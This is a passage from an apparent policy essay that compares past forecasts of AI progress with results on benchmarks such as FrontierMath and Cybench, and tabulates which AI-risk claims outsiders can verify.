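Many assessments depend on predictions, and some of these are now old enough to check. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

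Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Company leaders had the most to sell but made some of the smallest errors, which counts against dismissing their predictions as salesmanship. However, the results cover only one 18-month period. If progress happened to be fast in that period, optimists would look accurate whatever their reasons. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also chose which forecasts to score.

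Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers 2025 alone, shows milder forecasting errors. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, the subject that matters most to security agencies. Forecasters expected models to score 62 percent and they scored 82, so models failed 18 percent of the tasks, less than half the 38 percent expected.

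Forecasts of AI's effects have been less accurate, and have overestimated them. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that the economic transformation many of them expected has not happened. In the Active Site trial, novices with models likewise did far worse in the laboratory than forecasters had predicted.

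A government would be wise to assume that models will pass the next test sooner than most people expect. But it shouldn't raise its forecasts of attacks by the same amount, because an attack also requires someone willing and able to carry it out.

### What an outsider can check

Someone without a clearance or a developer's permission can still check a good deal:

| Claim | What an outsider can do |
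|---|---|
| An open-weight model helps with attacks | Download it and repeat the test, even years later |
| A public closed model has a certain ability | Pay to test it, though the developer may change or withdraw it |
| A developer weakened its safety policy | Compare the published versions |
| A foreign government used a model to hack someone | Look for matching traces, if the developer publishes them |
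| An unreleased model speeds up AI research | Very little without the developer's help |
| AGI would give one country decisive power | Examine the reasoning and assumptions |

Some arguments about motive depend on facts that outsiders can partly check. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, while Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Letters to lawmakers and successive drafts of the bills could show what Anthropic asked for, though not what its lobbyists said in private. Both accounts could be true, since a company can support one bill and resist another.
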